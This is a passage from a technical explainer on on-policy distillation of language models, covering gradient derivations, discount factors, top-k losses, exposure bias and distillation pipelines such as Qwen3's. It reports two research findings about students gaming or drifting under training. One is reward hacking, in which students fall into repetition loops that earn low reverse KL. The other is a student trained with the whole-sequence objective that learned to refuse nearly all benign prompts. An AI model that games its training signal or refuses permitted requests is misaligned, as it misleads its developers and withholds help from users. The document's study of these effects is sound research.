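Here every token's $s_t$ is paired with every token's score, including the scores of earlier tokens, which it could not have affected. Those pairs average out to zero. Once the student has reached a given prefix, the earlier scores are fixed numbers, and $s_t$ averages zero over the tokens the student might choose next, again because probabilities total 1. (For the same reason, subtracting a constant from every score, as Hao and colleagues nearly do, leaves the average gradient unchanged.) What remains is

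$$-\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{t' \ge t} a_{t'}\Big)\, s_t\Big]$$

So each token's credit includes its own score and all the divergence that comes after it. The inner sum is MiniLLM's $R_t$.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 to this sum, so that a score $n$ tokens later counts $\gamma^n$ times as much. The earlier MiniLLM example had three tokens with scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −3.0. Their advantages depend on the discount factor as follows.

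| Discount factor | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole sequence) | −3.3 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.95 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 0 (each token alone) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3.0 |

Thinking Machines uses a discount factor of zero, which drops this part of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{t' > t} a_{t'}\, s_t\Big]$$

With reverse KL, this is also the part that GKD leaves out by treating the sampled texts as a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning terms, dropping it turns a long task into a series of one-step tasks, one at each prefix. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a larger discount factor would be mathematically more correct, but found that it didn't improve results.

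### Why dropping later scores usually helps

One reason is that the whole-sequence estimate can be much noisier for long answers. Fu and colleagues work out the worst case for an answer of $T$ tokens, assuming that scores and gradients have a maximum size. The whole-sequence estimate multiplies a sum of $T$ scores by a sum of $T$ gradients, so its size can grow as $T^2$ and its variance as $T^4$. The token-level estimate adds up only $T$ products, so its variance can grow as $T^2$.

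These upper limits don't measure how noisy either estimate is in a real training run. The assumption is also slightly too strong, since the scores have no lower limit. Fu and colleagues checked the pattern in a toy task where a network of about 4,000 parameters learned to move a point along a line towards a target. In several runs, the gradient's variance with a discount factor of 0.75 or 1 stayed at least ten times as high as with smaller factors. With a factor of 1, the point often drifted away from its target.

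Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, found a problem that would remain even with unlimited samples. They call it future agreement bias. Whole-sequence training favours tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens.

They prove that the whole-sequence gradient at a given prefix is the same as the token-level reverse-KL gradient with an altered teacher:

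$$\bar q(v) \propto q(v)\, \exp\big(-K(v)\big)$$

where $K(v)$ is the total reverse KL over the rest of the answer after token $v$. Suppose the teacher chooses opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time, and that the total divergence over the rest is 2.0 after A and 0.1 after B. The weights become 0.9 × exp(−2.0), or 0.12, and 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or 0.09. The student is now learning from a teacher that picks B about 43% of the time. In long answers the effect can be far stronger, because $K$ is a total. An average divergence of only 0.02 per token adds up to 20 over a thousand tokens, and with that value for A the altered teacher would practically never choose it.

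The distortion fades as the student learns to continue from A, but the student may stop writing A before that happens. Strauss and colleagues analyse this in a simple task where the student must find one leaf of a branching tree. The teacher almost always takes the correct branch, but if the first step is wrong, it chooses at random from then on. An untrained student also chooses at random, so the two agree perfectly on the wrong side of the tree. Whole-sequence training sends the student there after a single update. For a tree of depth $L$, the time to recover grows at least exponentially in $L^2$, while token-level training needs on the order of $L \log L$ updates.

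They found something similar with real language models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful and half benign, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign ones. With the whole-sequence objective, the student learned to refuse nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, which leaves little room for the two models' predictions to differ, whereas helpful answers can vary widely. Students trained with token-level objectives moved towards the teacher's refusal rates instead. The bias may also explain MiniLLM's very short and repetitive outputs.

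Future agreement bias isn't always harmful. If a problem has several solutions and the one the teacher is most likely to produce is hard for the student to learn, whole-sequence training can steer the student towards an easier one, as Strauss and colleagues demonstrate on an arithmetic task. The token-level objective would keep pushing the student towards the harder solution. Still, the refusal experiment is a strong argument against using the more "correct" whole-sequence gradient by default, because the student moved so far from the teacher it was supposed to imitate.

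### The same gradient without a reinforcement learning trainer

At a fixed prefix, the sampled-token score gives the right gradient for the full comparison on average. With $D$ for the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, the derivation for complete outputs carries over to single tokens:

$$-\nabla D = \sum_k p(k)\, \log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}\, \nabla \log p(k) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim p}\big[a(k)\, \nabla \log p(k)\big]$$

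where $a(k)$ is the score that token $k$ would get. The sum in the middle uses every token in the vocabulary. The average on the right is what the reinforcement learning loop estimates from a single draw. Neither version includes later scores, so neither equals the whole-sequence gradient.

The earlier three-token example shows how much the two can differ on a single draw. The teacher's probabilities were 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and the narrow student's were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A sampled token with score $a$ and student probability $p$ moves its own logit by $a(1-p)$ and every other logit by $-a$ times the student's probability for that other token.

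| Token drawn | How often | Score | Push on logit 1 | Push on logit 2 | Push on logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 98% | −0.68 | −0.014 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Token 2 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1% | +3.90 | −3.82 | −0.04 | +3.86 |
| Average, equal to the full-vocabulary gradient | | | −0.052 | +0.006 | +0.045 |

The student should learn to use token 3 more. With full-vocabulary training, it gets a push of 0.045 in that direction every time it reaches this prefix. With sampled-token training, it usually gets a tiny push that favours tokens 2 and 3 equally, although token 2 is a bad choice. In about one draw in a hundred, it instead gets a push 85 times the average.

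The sampled-token version needs a reinforcement learning update because differentiating its loss directly gives no useful gradient. The full-vocabulary loss is a formula in the student's probabilities, so ordinary training software can differentiate it. But if the software differentiated $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$ for a single sampled token, the teacher's term, $\log q(y_t)$, would vanish because it doesn't depend on the student's weights. The remaining gradient, $\nabla \log p(y_t)$, averages to zero, so the student would learn nothing from it. The software has to treat the score as a fixed weight on the token instead, as a reinforcement learning trainer does with an advantage.

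Token-level distillation therefore doesn't require this kind of trainer. The trainer estimates a gradient that supervised-style training can compute exactly at each prefix if the teacher's full probabilities are available. The gradient for an outcome reward can't be computed this way, because nobody has a formula for how changing one token changes the chance of a correct final answer.

### Sampled token, top-k or full vocabulary

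Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* that the full comparison for a 1,000-token answer from a Qwen model requires about 150 million teacher log-probabilities, one for each of the roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries at every token. At two bytes each, they take up 300 megabytes. The sampled-token and top-$k$ versions don't need most of these log-probabilities.

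| | Sampled token | Top-k, with k = 32 | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher log-probabilities for a 1,000-token answer | 1,000 | 32,000 | About 150 million |
| Noise from the draw at a given prefix | High | None | None |
| Bias against per-token reverse KL | None, if the student samples from its unmodified probabilities | Yes, because it ignores tokens outside the chosen set | None |
| Later scores | Left out | Left out | Left out |

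The teacher does one forward pass over the answer in all three cases. They differ in how many numbers the software has to store and send, which matters most when the teacher runs on a separate server. In all three, the student's random choices still determine which prefixes it trains on, so some noise remains.

The top $k$ tokens can be chosen from either model. Patiño and colleagues take the student's most likely tokens for reverse KL and the teacher's for forward KL, which matches how each divergence weights the vocabulary. Fu and colleagues use reverse KL on the teacher's top 32 tokens and rescale both models' probabilities on that set to add up to 1. With this rescaling, the loss can be zero even when the two models disagree. For example, if $k = 2$ and the teacher gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1, both pairs rescale to 0.67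 and 0.33. The loss is then zero, although the student puts 70% of its probability on other tokens.

Leaving out the rescaling is worse, and it made training collapse quickly in Fu and colleagues' experiments. This may be because, without rescaling, each term $p \log(p/q)$ is lowest when $p$ is about 37% of $q$, so the student can reduce its loss by moving probability onto tokens left out of the loss.

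Fu and colleagues compared several versions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and a teacher of the same size. They trained the student on mathematics alone and then on mathematics alternating with ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Mathematics only | Mathematics and household tasks |
|---|---|---|
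| Student before distillation | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| Sampled token, ignoring mismatched special tokens | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Teacher's top 32 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Student's top tokens, with a correction for the rest | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Teacher's top tokens, with a correction for the rest | 38.1 | 33.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 | 56.0 |

The advantage of top-$k$ over the sampled token is smaller than it looks. In mathematics-only training, 4.3 of the 5.3 points disappear once the sampled-token version ignores special tokens that the two models write differently. The top-$k$ runs also used top-$p$ sampling, which stops the student from choosing very unlikely tokens, and the sampled-token runs did not. When Fu and colleagues gave both versions top-$p$ sampling, accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, was 23.6% with top-$k$ and 21.6% with the sampled token. Without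 top-$p$ sampling, accuracy was 17.7% with top-$k$ and 20.4% with the sampled token. These results make sense if the student has to stay close to the tokens that the top-$k$ loss covers.

The two corrected versions in the table add a sampled score for tokens outside the top $k$, which removes the bias in principle, but they did worse than the biased version in both settings. Fu and colleagues don't treat the ranking as settled, and their other variants gave inconsistent results. Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's top 32 gave the best average in mathematics-only training (42.9) and the worst in mixed training (26.9). On this evidence, bias from cutting off the vocabulary isn't the main practical problem, though the best way to choose the tokens is still unclear.

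Strauss and colleagues' analysis covers a weakness that more teacher data can't fix. They study exact divergences rather than sampled or top-$k$ estimates, and find that reverse KL learns slowly when the student starts with a very low probability for the right token. The gradients for the logit of a token $v$ at a given prefix explain this:

$$\text{reverse KL: } p(v)\Big[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + D\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } q(v) - p(v)$$

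Both formulas give how strongly training pushes up a token's logit. The reverse KL formula includes the student's probability for that token as a factor. For the third token in the three-token example, the push is 0.045 under reverse KL and 0.485 under forward KL.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to complete programs that use Python functions released after the student was. With forward KL, the student quickly learned to produce function names to which it had initially assigned very low probability. It learned them much more slowly with reverse KL, even though the loss compared the student's and teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary at every position. So one difficulty of reinforcement learning, that a model rarely samples outputs to which it assigns low probability, partly carries over to reverse KL even without sampling noise. On mathematics, where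 their students already had some competence, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better.

### Distillation as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The link between the two methods also holds at the level of the objective. Reinforcement learning often maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

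Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Yang and colleagues set the reward to $\log \frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, which is high for outputs that the teacher likes more than the reference does, and set $\beta$ to 1. Writing out the penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log q(y) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log p(y) + \log p_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log q(y) - \log p(y)\big] = -\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

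The reference cancels. Maximising this reward with this penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to the teacher, whichever reference model is used.

The reference model's probability cancels out, as the token to which the student gave probability 0.6 and the teacher 0.06 shows. If the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is log(0.06/0.3), or −1.61, and the penalty is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, so the reward minus the penalty is −2.30. If the reference gives it 0.02, the reward is 1.10 and the penalty is 3.40, so the difference is again −2.30.

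If the reference is the teacher, the reward is always zero and only the penalty remains, which is Thinking Machines' one-line change. If the reference gives every output the same probability, the objective becomes the teacher's log-probability plus the student's entropy. The entropy term keeps the student from producing only the teacher's most likely answer. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in a blog version of their work, therefore call on-policy distillation a special case of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

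Because the reference can be any model, we can learn little from the identity alone about how distillation behaves. The identity becomes useful when the reward and the penalty have different weights, because the reference then no longer cancels. Yang and colleagues use reward weights above one to try to train a student that outperforms its teacher.

The identity also works in the opposite direction. For any reward and any positive $\beta$, the best possible student has probabilities

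$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

and maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to $p^*$. In this sense, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is distillation from a teacher that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the imaginary teacher solves it 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.9% of the time.

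This imaginary teacher's next-token probabilities are hard to compute because they depend on how often the reference model would go on to succeed after each possible token, and estimating that takes many complete attempts. A real teacher supplies its next-token probabilities in one forward pass. If it learned in training which steps lead to good answers, those probabilities already partly reflect what comes later. This is probably why ignoring later scores does so little damage. A student that can match the teacher at every prefix will also match it over whole answers.

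The comparison covers only reinforcement learning with the penalty, which is optional. Yang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to zero when they trained their own teachers with GRPO, and the formula for $p^*$ is undefined in that case.

### Where the likeness ends

On-policy distillation has no checker like the one in RLVR. Success means writing what the teacher would have written.

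Thinking Machines illustrates the difference with a question from SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that test common sense. The task is to work out how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could solve it, and gave its heaviest penalties to tokens that began phrases leading the student astray. The final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

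The teacher's scores are better for assigning blame than the single advantage GRPO would have given the whole answer, because they showed where the student could have taken a different approach. If the student learns to choose differently there, it should rarely reach the wrong conclusion.

This works only because the teacher interpreted the question correctly. If it had also treated the problem as arithmetic, the opening tokens would have scored well and training would have made the student more likely to repeat its mistake. The teacher can also penalize a correct step because it is unusual. If the student gives such a step a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it only 0.06, the step scores −2.30, the same as a mistake with those probabilities. A checker would reward an answer containing that step as long as the final result was right.

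Yang and colleagues' experiments show how closely the outcome of distillation depends on the teacher. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, then used it to teach the same model without GRPO training. Across four sets of contest problems, the student's average rose from 15.4% to 46.5%, almost exactly the teacher's 46.0%. Its answers also became about as long as the teacher's. Distillation therefore copied behaviour that the teacher had learned through trial and error with GRPO.

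Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour high probability, but this claim is too strong for the scores used in training. It holds if the student matches the teacher everywhere, whereas training only uses scores at individual prefixes. Fu and colleagues found that once the student was in a repetition loop, the teacher could give high probability to the loop's next token, so a useless continuation scored well. MiniLLM's students also reduced their reverse KL while producing degenerate text. Thinking Machines and Fu and colleagues both suggest combining the teacher's scores with outcome rewards, so that a checker would catch errors that the teacher's scores don't penalise.

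## Does training on the student's own outputs cure exposure bias?

Training on the student's own outputs removes the original mismatch, because the student gets feedback on the kind of text it has to continue at test time. *OPRD* (2026), which presents a variant of the method, claims that this "eliminates the exposure-bias gap". The claim is correct for the prefixes, but the teacher now has to grade text that it would never have written, and its feedback there can be unreliable. Student-written text usually gives better results than fixed text, though the evidence is more mixed than the theory suggests. Letting the teacher rewrite the student's text can work better still.

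### How errors compound

If each token a student writes has a 0.001 probability of being one its teacher would never write, about 99.3% of the student's 5,000-token answers will contain at least one such token. The probability of an answer containing none is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%.

If the student recovers immediately, each departure produces only one bad token. But a student trained only on the teacher's prefixes may never recover, in which case everything after the first departure is bad.

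| Length of answer | Average number of bad tokens if the student recovers at once | Average number if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | About 4,000 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the first number and almost quadruples the second. Ross and colleagues, who introduced DAgger, proved general versions of both patterns. Let $J$ be the total cost over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\varepsilon$ be how often the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the expert gets into. Then

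$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps after it. If $\varepsilon'$ is instead the rate of disagreement in situations the learner itself gets into, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

$u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger trains the learner to make $\varepsilon'$ small, so if $u$ is fixed, the extra cost grows only linearly with length.

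These are upper limits and can be very loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 5,000 tokens, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 25,000, which is more than the number of tokens.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic result to language models, assuming that the student's average error on the teacher's prefixes is at most $\varepsilon$ at every position. It measures error by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The theorem is about the total variation between whole outputs of length $L$, but that distance can't exceed $L\varepsilon$, so the quadratic growth applies to the sum of the errors over all positions instead. This matters for trace SFT because a student with a small enough error per token rarely leaves the teacher's path. At one departure per million tokens, only 0.5% of 5,000-token answers contain one.

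### Which conditions does language-model training meet?

DAgger needs an expert that can label any situation the learner gets into. A language-model teacher can do this easily because it can compute next-token probabilities for any prefix.

The other conditions are harder to meet. A small student may be unable to match the teacher even on its own prefixes, which would keep $\varepsilon'$ high. DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the learning algorithm does almost as well over all rounds of training as the best single model. Researchers can prove this for simple models with convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, but not for large neural networks. On-policy distillation also discards old rollouts, which DAgger keeps.

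The most important condition is that $u$ stays small. In a racing game, an expert can steer back to the middle of the road from almost anywhere, so one mistake does little harm. In a mathematics answer, the teacher would have to go back and correct the earlier error. If it continues from the false result, one mistake can spoil the rest of the answer, making $u$ close to $T$ and $uT\varepsilon'$ quadratic in $T$ again. On-policy distillation therefore has the linear bound only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

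### Does it matter who wrote the text?

In experiments with T5 models, Agarwal and colleagues varied λ, the share of training batches that the student writes. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, accuracy typically rose with λ above 25%, and using only student-written solutions was better than using fixed solutions or a mixture. On translation, λ = 1 also gave the best results, averaged over three runs. On XSum, both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 consistently beat λ = 0. The earlier result that 5% of the articles were enough to beat word-level distillation on all of them also suggests that training on the student's own outputs helps.

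Some of these gains may come from training on new text rather than from reducing exposure bias. The roughly 5,300 fixed GSM8K solutions came from an earlier project, not from the teacher, and the student had already trained on them for 10,000 steps before distillation began. It probably had little left to learn from them, while on-policy training gave it new text at every step. The XSum result has a similar problem, because a student can write many different summaries of one article. Separating the two effects would require comparing fresh student text with equally fresh teacher text.

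More recent results are mixed. In *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and on-policy distillation on arithmetic, HumanEval programming problems and dialogue summarization. They scored the summaries by how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's output in a pairwise comparison.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | Dialogue summaries |
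|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after fine-tuning | 30.7 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 54.0 |
| Distillation on fixed text | 33.4 | 26.8 | 34.5 | 54.3 |
| Distillation on student text | 35.1 | 22.9 | 35.3 | 54.3 |
| Teacher | 74.7 | 64.7 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

Training on student-written text helped a little on arithmetic and made no difference to the summaries. On programming, it left the student less likely to succeed in a single attempt than before distillation. Jang and colleagues blame poor student text, which makes the teacher's feedback noisy. In one of their examples, the student writes that it needs to subtract the number of pine trees from the total, then stops without giving an answer.

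Veto gets better results than plain on-policy distillation by changing the target. It multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by a power of the student's own, which weakens the push towards tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. It reached 39.9 on GSM8K and 29.0 on HumanEval pass@1. The student still generates the text, so plain on-policy distillation was not making full use of it.

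Training on fixed text can also work as well as training on the student's own text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained one student on several specialist teachers and found that carefully tuned off-policy methods recovered the specialists' skills about as well as on-policy distillation. The paper also cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning matched an expert trained with reinforcement learning when the student and the expert shared a base model. This fits the $L\varepsilon$ limit, because a student that starts close to its teacher can probably reach a low error per token on the teacher's text. For agents, the paper cites less reassuring results from other studies, which found successful transfer on single tasks but worse performance when they combined tasks.

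### How serious was the problem to begin with?

Even before on-policy distillation became common, some researchers doubted that exposure bias mattered much. Tianxing He and colleagues argued in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) that language models can often recover from distorted prefixes, which counteracts exposure bias. But Agarwal and colleagues cite three later papers that link exposure bias to poor text.

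Arora and colleagues (2022) also proposed measuring exposure bias by comparing the error a model accumulates when continuing its own text with the error it accumulates on reference text. Gu and colleagues applied this measure to MiniLLM and found that the excess error stopped growing after about 150 tokens, while it kept growing for students trained on fixed text. This is fairly direct evidence that on-policy training reduces exposure bias, although MiniLLM also changed the divergence, which could explain part of the difference.

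Exposure bias can also be reduced without training on student-written text. *DistillLens* (2026) describes a method that trains on fixed text but also compares the teacher's and student's intermediate layers. The method lowered measured exposure bias considerably, and the student's average Rouge-L score was 21.1, compared with 17.2 for ordinary forward-KL distillation. The paper still reports that on-policy methods generally score higher than off-policy ones but train more slowly.

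He et al.'s doubt seems more convincing for open-ended text than for long reasoning. An odd sentence in a story leaves many good ways to continue, but a wrong intermediate result in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer unless the model goes back and corrects it. Reasoning traces often contain the teacher's own false starts and corrections, so trace SFT gives the student some practice at recovering, though only from the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes. That practice may partly explain why trace SFT works so well on answers thousands of tokens long.

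### How reliable is the teacher on the student's text?

Fu and colleagues studied this with a student that started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that was the same model further fine-tuned on reasoning. Even so, they found that the gaps between the two models' log-probabilities were more widely spread later in the rollouts, with more extreme values.

They describe two problems with the sampled-token score besides the repetition loops mentioned earlier. At the start of training, most tokens got a negative score, so the few positive ones had a large influence, and these could be filler words. The score also treats differences in tokenization as differences in meaning. The student and teacher can write the marker that opens a block of reasoning with the same characters but split it into different tokens, and the teacher then gives the student's first token a very low probability. This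 is a software problem rather than exposure bias. Ignoring such tokens closed only about a fifth of the student's remaining gap to its teacher on mathematics.

Fu and colleagues' main remedy, described in the previous section, combines a comparison over the teacher's top 32 tokens with top-$p$ sampling. Of the two, only the sampling changes the prefixes. In mixed training, the student's success rate on household tasks rose from 21.9% to 95.3%, the same as its teacher's, while the sampled-token version reached 90.6%. On mathematics, the student was still about 14 points behind its teacher. Fu and colleagues say that better token-level feedback solves only part of the problem.

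Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that no change to the loss is enough, because the bad prefix remains. They call this problem prefix failure, meaning that the student has made an error and no continuation can reach the right answer without retracting part of what the student has already written.

Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and starts using the result. A good teacher then splits its next-token probability between continuing the calculation and starting a correction with a word such as "Wait". Reverse KL gives the correction little weight because the student rarely writes "Wait" there, while forward KL gives it a lot of weight, which can make training unstable. In both cases the rollout continues with 54. The teacher may give "Wait" a high probability again at the next token, but the rollout doesn't contain "Wait", so the teacher never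 provides probabilities for what should come after it.

This limits a single rollout, but training uses many. If the student learns to write "Wait", its later rollouts will include attempts at a correction, and the teacher can grade those too. Jiang and colleagues agree that learning the first word can trigger self-correction, but note that the rest of the correction then depends on the student's own ability.

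### Letting the teacher rewrite the rollout

Jiang and colleagues' solution, trajectory-refined distillation (TRD), adds a rewriting step.

1. The student writes an answer to the problem.
2. The teacher reads the problem and the student's answer, and writes an improved version.
3. The student trains on the improved version with forward KL over the full vocabulary. The teacher can still see the original answer when it gives its probabilities, but the student sees only the problem and the new text.

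Two Qwen3 students trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a fixed 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The figures below are averages over five sets of contest problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Who wrote the training text | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The dataset | 24.5 | 34.3 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | The student | 25.3 | 35.8 |
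| On-policy distillation, top-$k$ reverse KL | The student | 26.2 | 35.8 |
| Speculative knowledge distillation | Student and teacher, token by token | 21.6 | 36.5 |
| TRD | The teacher, revising the student's answer | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| GRPO | The student | 26.1 | 37.1 |

The top-$k$ loss, which follows Fu and colleagues, improved the smaller student's average by about a point and made no difference to the larger one's. TRD beat ordinary forward-KL distillation by 1.6 and 2.1 points, and it beat GRPO by about 0.8 points for both students.

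TRD and forward-KL on-policy distillation use the same teacher and divergence, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the training text. In that comparison, text the student had not written worked better. The test is imperfect because TRD's teacher is also given the student's answer.

Strictly speaking, TRD isn't on-policy, because the teacher writes the prefixes that the student trains on. Jiang and colleagues call the teacher's text on-policy in a looser sense, requiring only that the student gives it a probability above zero. But the softmax function gives every text a probability above zero, so this condition excludes nothing. A better argument for TRD is that the teacher starts from the student's answer and tends to keep its approach. The resulting text is probably closer to what the student would write than text the teacher wrote from scratch.

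Another approach is to keep only the student's correct answers. In a self-distillation setup with eight attempts per problem, this took 7.8 times as long as TRD in total and gave worse results. It also can't help with problems the student never solves.

Other methods have the teacher step in during the rollout. *Backtracking When It Strays* returns to an error-free prefix and generates a correction from there. Jiang and colleagues also describe Relay-OPD and OLIVE. In Relay-OPD, the teacher briefly takes over when it would make a correction and the student would not. OLIVE trains the student on the teacher's continuations of student-written prefixes, which is quite close to DAgger, except that the expert provides a whole continuation instead of a single action.

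### Stopping rollouts early

If the teacher's feedback gets worse as the rollout gets longer, another option is to stop the rollout earlier. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes several ways to do this. Early Stopping Rollout uses a fixed cutoff. Progressive On-Policy Distillation starts with a short cutoff and extends it during training, on the assumption that feedback on later text is least reliable early in training. Prune-OPD gives less weight to later text where the teacher's and student's most likely tokens no longer overlap.

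Stopping rollouts at a fixed length brings back some exposure bias. If every training rollout ends at 2,000 tokens and the student writes 10,000 at test time, it has had no feedback on prefixes longer than 2,000 tokens, which it faces for most of the answer. What it learned on shorter prefixes may carry over, but the original argument for on-policy training was that developers shouldn't rely on this.

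Zhang and colleagues avoid a fixed cutoff with STOPD, which stops each rollout at a random point and gives later tokens more weight. Suppose the maximum length is 16,000 tokens, divided into blocks of 1,000. STOPD picks a block at random, and the student writes to the end of it unless the answer finishes first. Every rollout includes the first block, so tokens there get a weight of 1. Only a quarter of the draws allow the student to reach the thirteenth block, so tokens there get a weight of 4, and tokens in the last block get a weight of 16. On average, every part of a long answer then contributes as much to the total gradient as it would with complete rollouts. If the stopping point were chosen from individual tokens instead of blocks, the last token would need a weight of 16,000, and the rare rollouts that reached it would produce huge updates.

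In tests on mathematics, programming and instruction following, students using STOPD generated 25–48% fewer tokens than with complete rollouts and reached about the same accuracy. The students had 1.7 to 30 billion parameters and the teachers had 4 to 235 billion. STOPD is useful mainly because it saves computation. Its weights restore the influence of late feedback whether or not that feedback is reliable, so it doesn't solve the teacher's problem with unfamiliar prefixes.

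### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value should always mean behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. The repetition loops noted in the previous section are a problem for this claim. Zhang and colleagues' method, KL Agreement Trap Termination, even treats a long stretch of low KL as a reason to stop a rollout.

Suppose a student enters a loop with a token that adds 3 to the reverse KL, and each of the 999 repeated tokens that follow adds 0.01. The total is about 13. A sensible solution of the same length that adds 0.05 per token has a total of 50, almost four times as much, so minimizing reverse KL favors the loop.

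Whether the student learns to exploit this depends on how the gradient is computed. Under whole-sequence training, future agreement bias can reward the student for entering the loop, which is reward hacking. Thinking Machines uses a discount factor of zero, so the token that starts the loop gets its full penalty of 3 and no credit for what follows. Token-level training therefore doesn't reward the student for entering a loop, but it provides very little signal for leaving one. If the teacher is more confident than the student about the next repeated token, the update makes the repetition more likely.

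One version of the claim is mathematically sound. If the reverse KL over complete outputs is $K$, then by Pinsker's inequality the student's probability of producing any given kind of output can exceed the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With $K = 0.02$, the limit is 10 percentage points, so a student whose teacher never gets stuck in loops could get stuck at most 10% of the time. But for 5,000-token answers, $K = 0.02$ requires an average reverse KL of 0.000004 per token. At 0.01 per token, $K$ is 50 and the inequality rules out nothing. Low reverse KL is therefore a strong guarantee only for a student that already matches its teacher almost exactly, and even then the student will copy the teacher's mistakes.

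## How do post-training pipelines use it?

Developers use on-policy distillation to build small models from a large one, to merge several specialised models, and to restore abilities that a model lost in later training. For the Qwen3 models of 2025, the teachers were larger than the students. In most of the 2026 pipelines, the teachers are specialised or earlier versions of the student, so developers don't need a larger model. Developers usually report that the step worked, but few compare it with alternatives.

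### Qwen3's strong-to-weak pipeline

The Qwen3 family has eight models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages of post-training. The larger one has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

1. **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from an earlier model, QwQ-32B. It left out problems that a 72-billion-parameter model could solve without written reasoning. It also kept the dataset small and the training short, so that the model would pick up the habit of reasoning and still have room to improve.
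2. **Reasoning RL.** The model trained with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 steps, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** Further fine-tuning taught the model to answer either after long reasoning (thinking mode) or directly (non-thinking mode), depending on a flag in the prompt.
4. **General RL.** The model trained on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools, with a mixture of rule-based and model-based rewards.

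The other six models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, skipped the four stages and were distilled in two phases. The team first fine-tuned them on teacher outputs in both modes. Each student then wrote its own answers in either mode and trained to match the logits of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student could learn the results of all four stages together from the teacher's probabilities.

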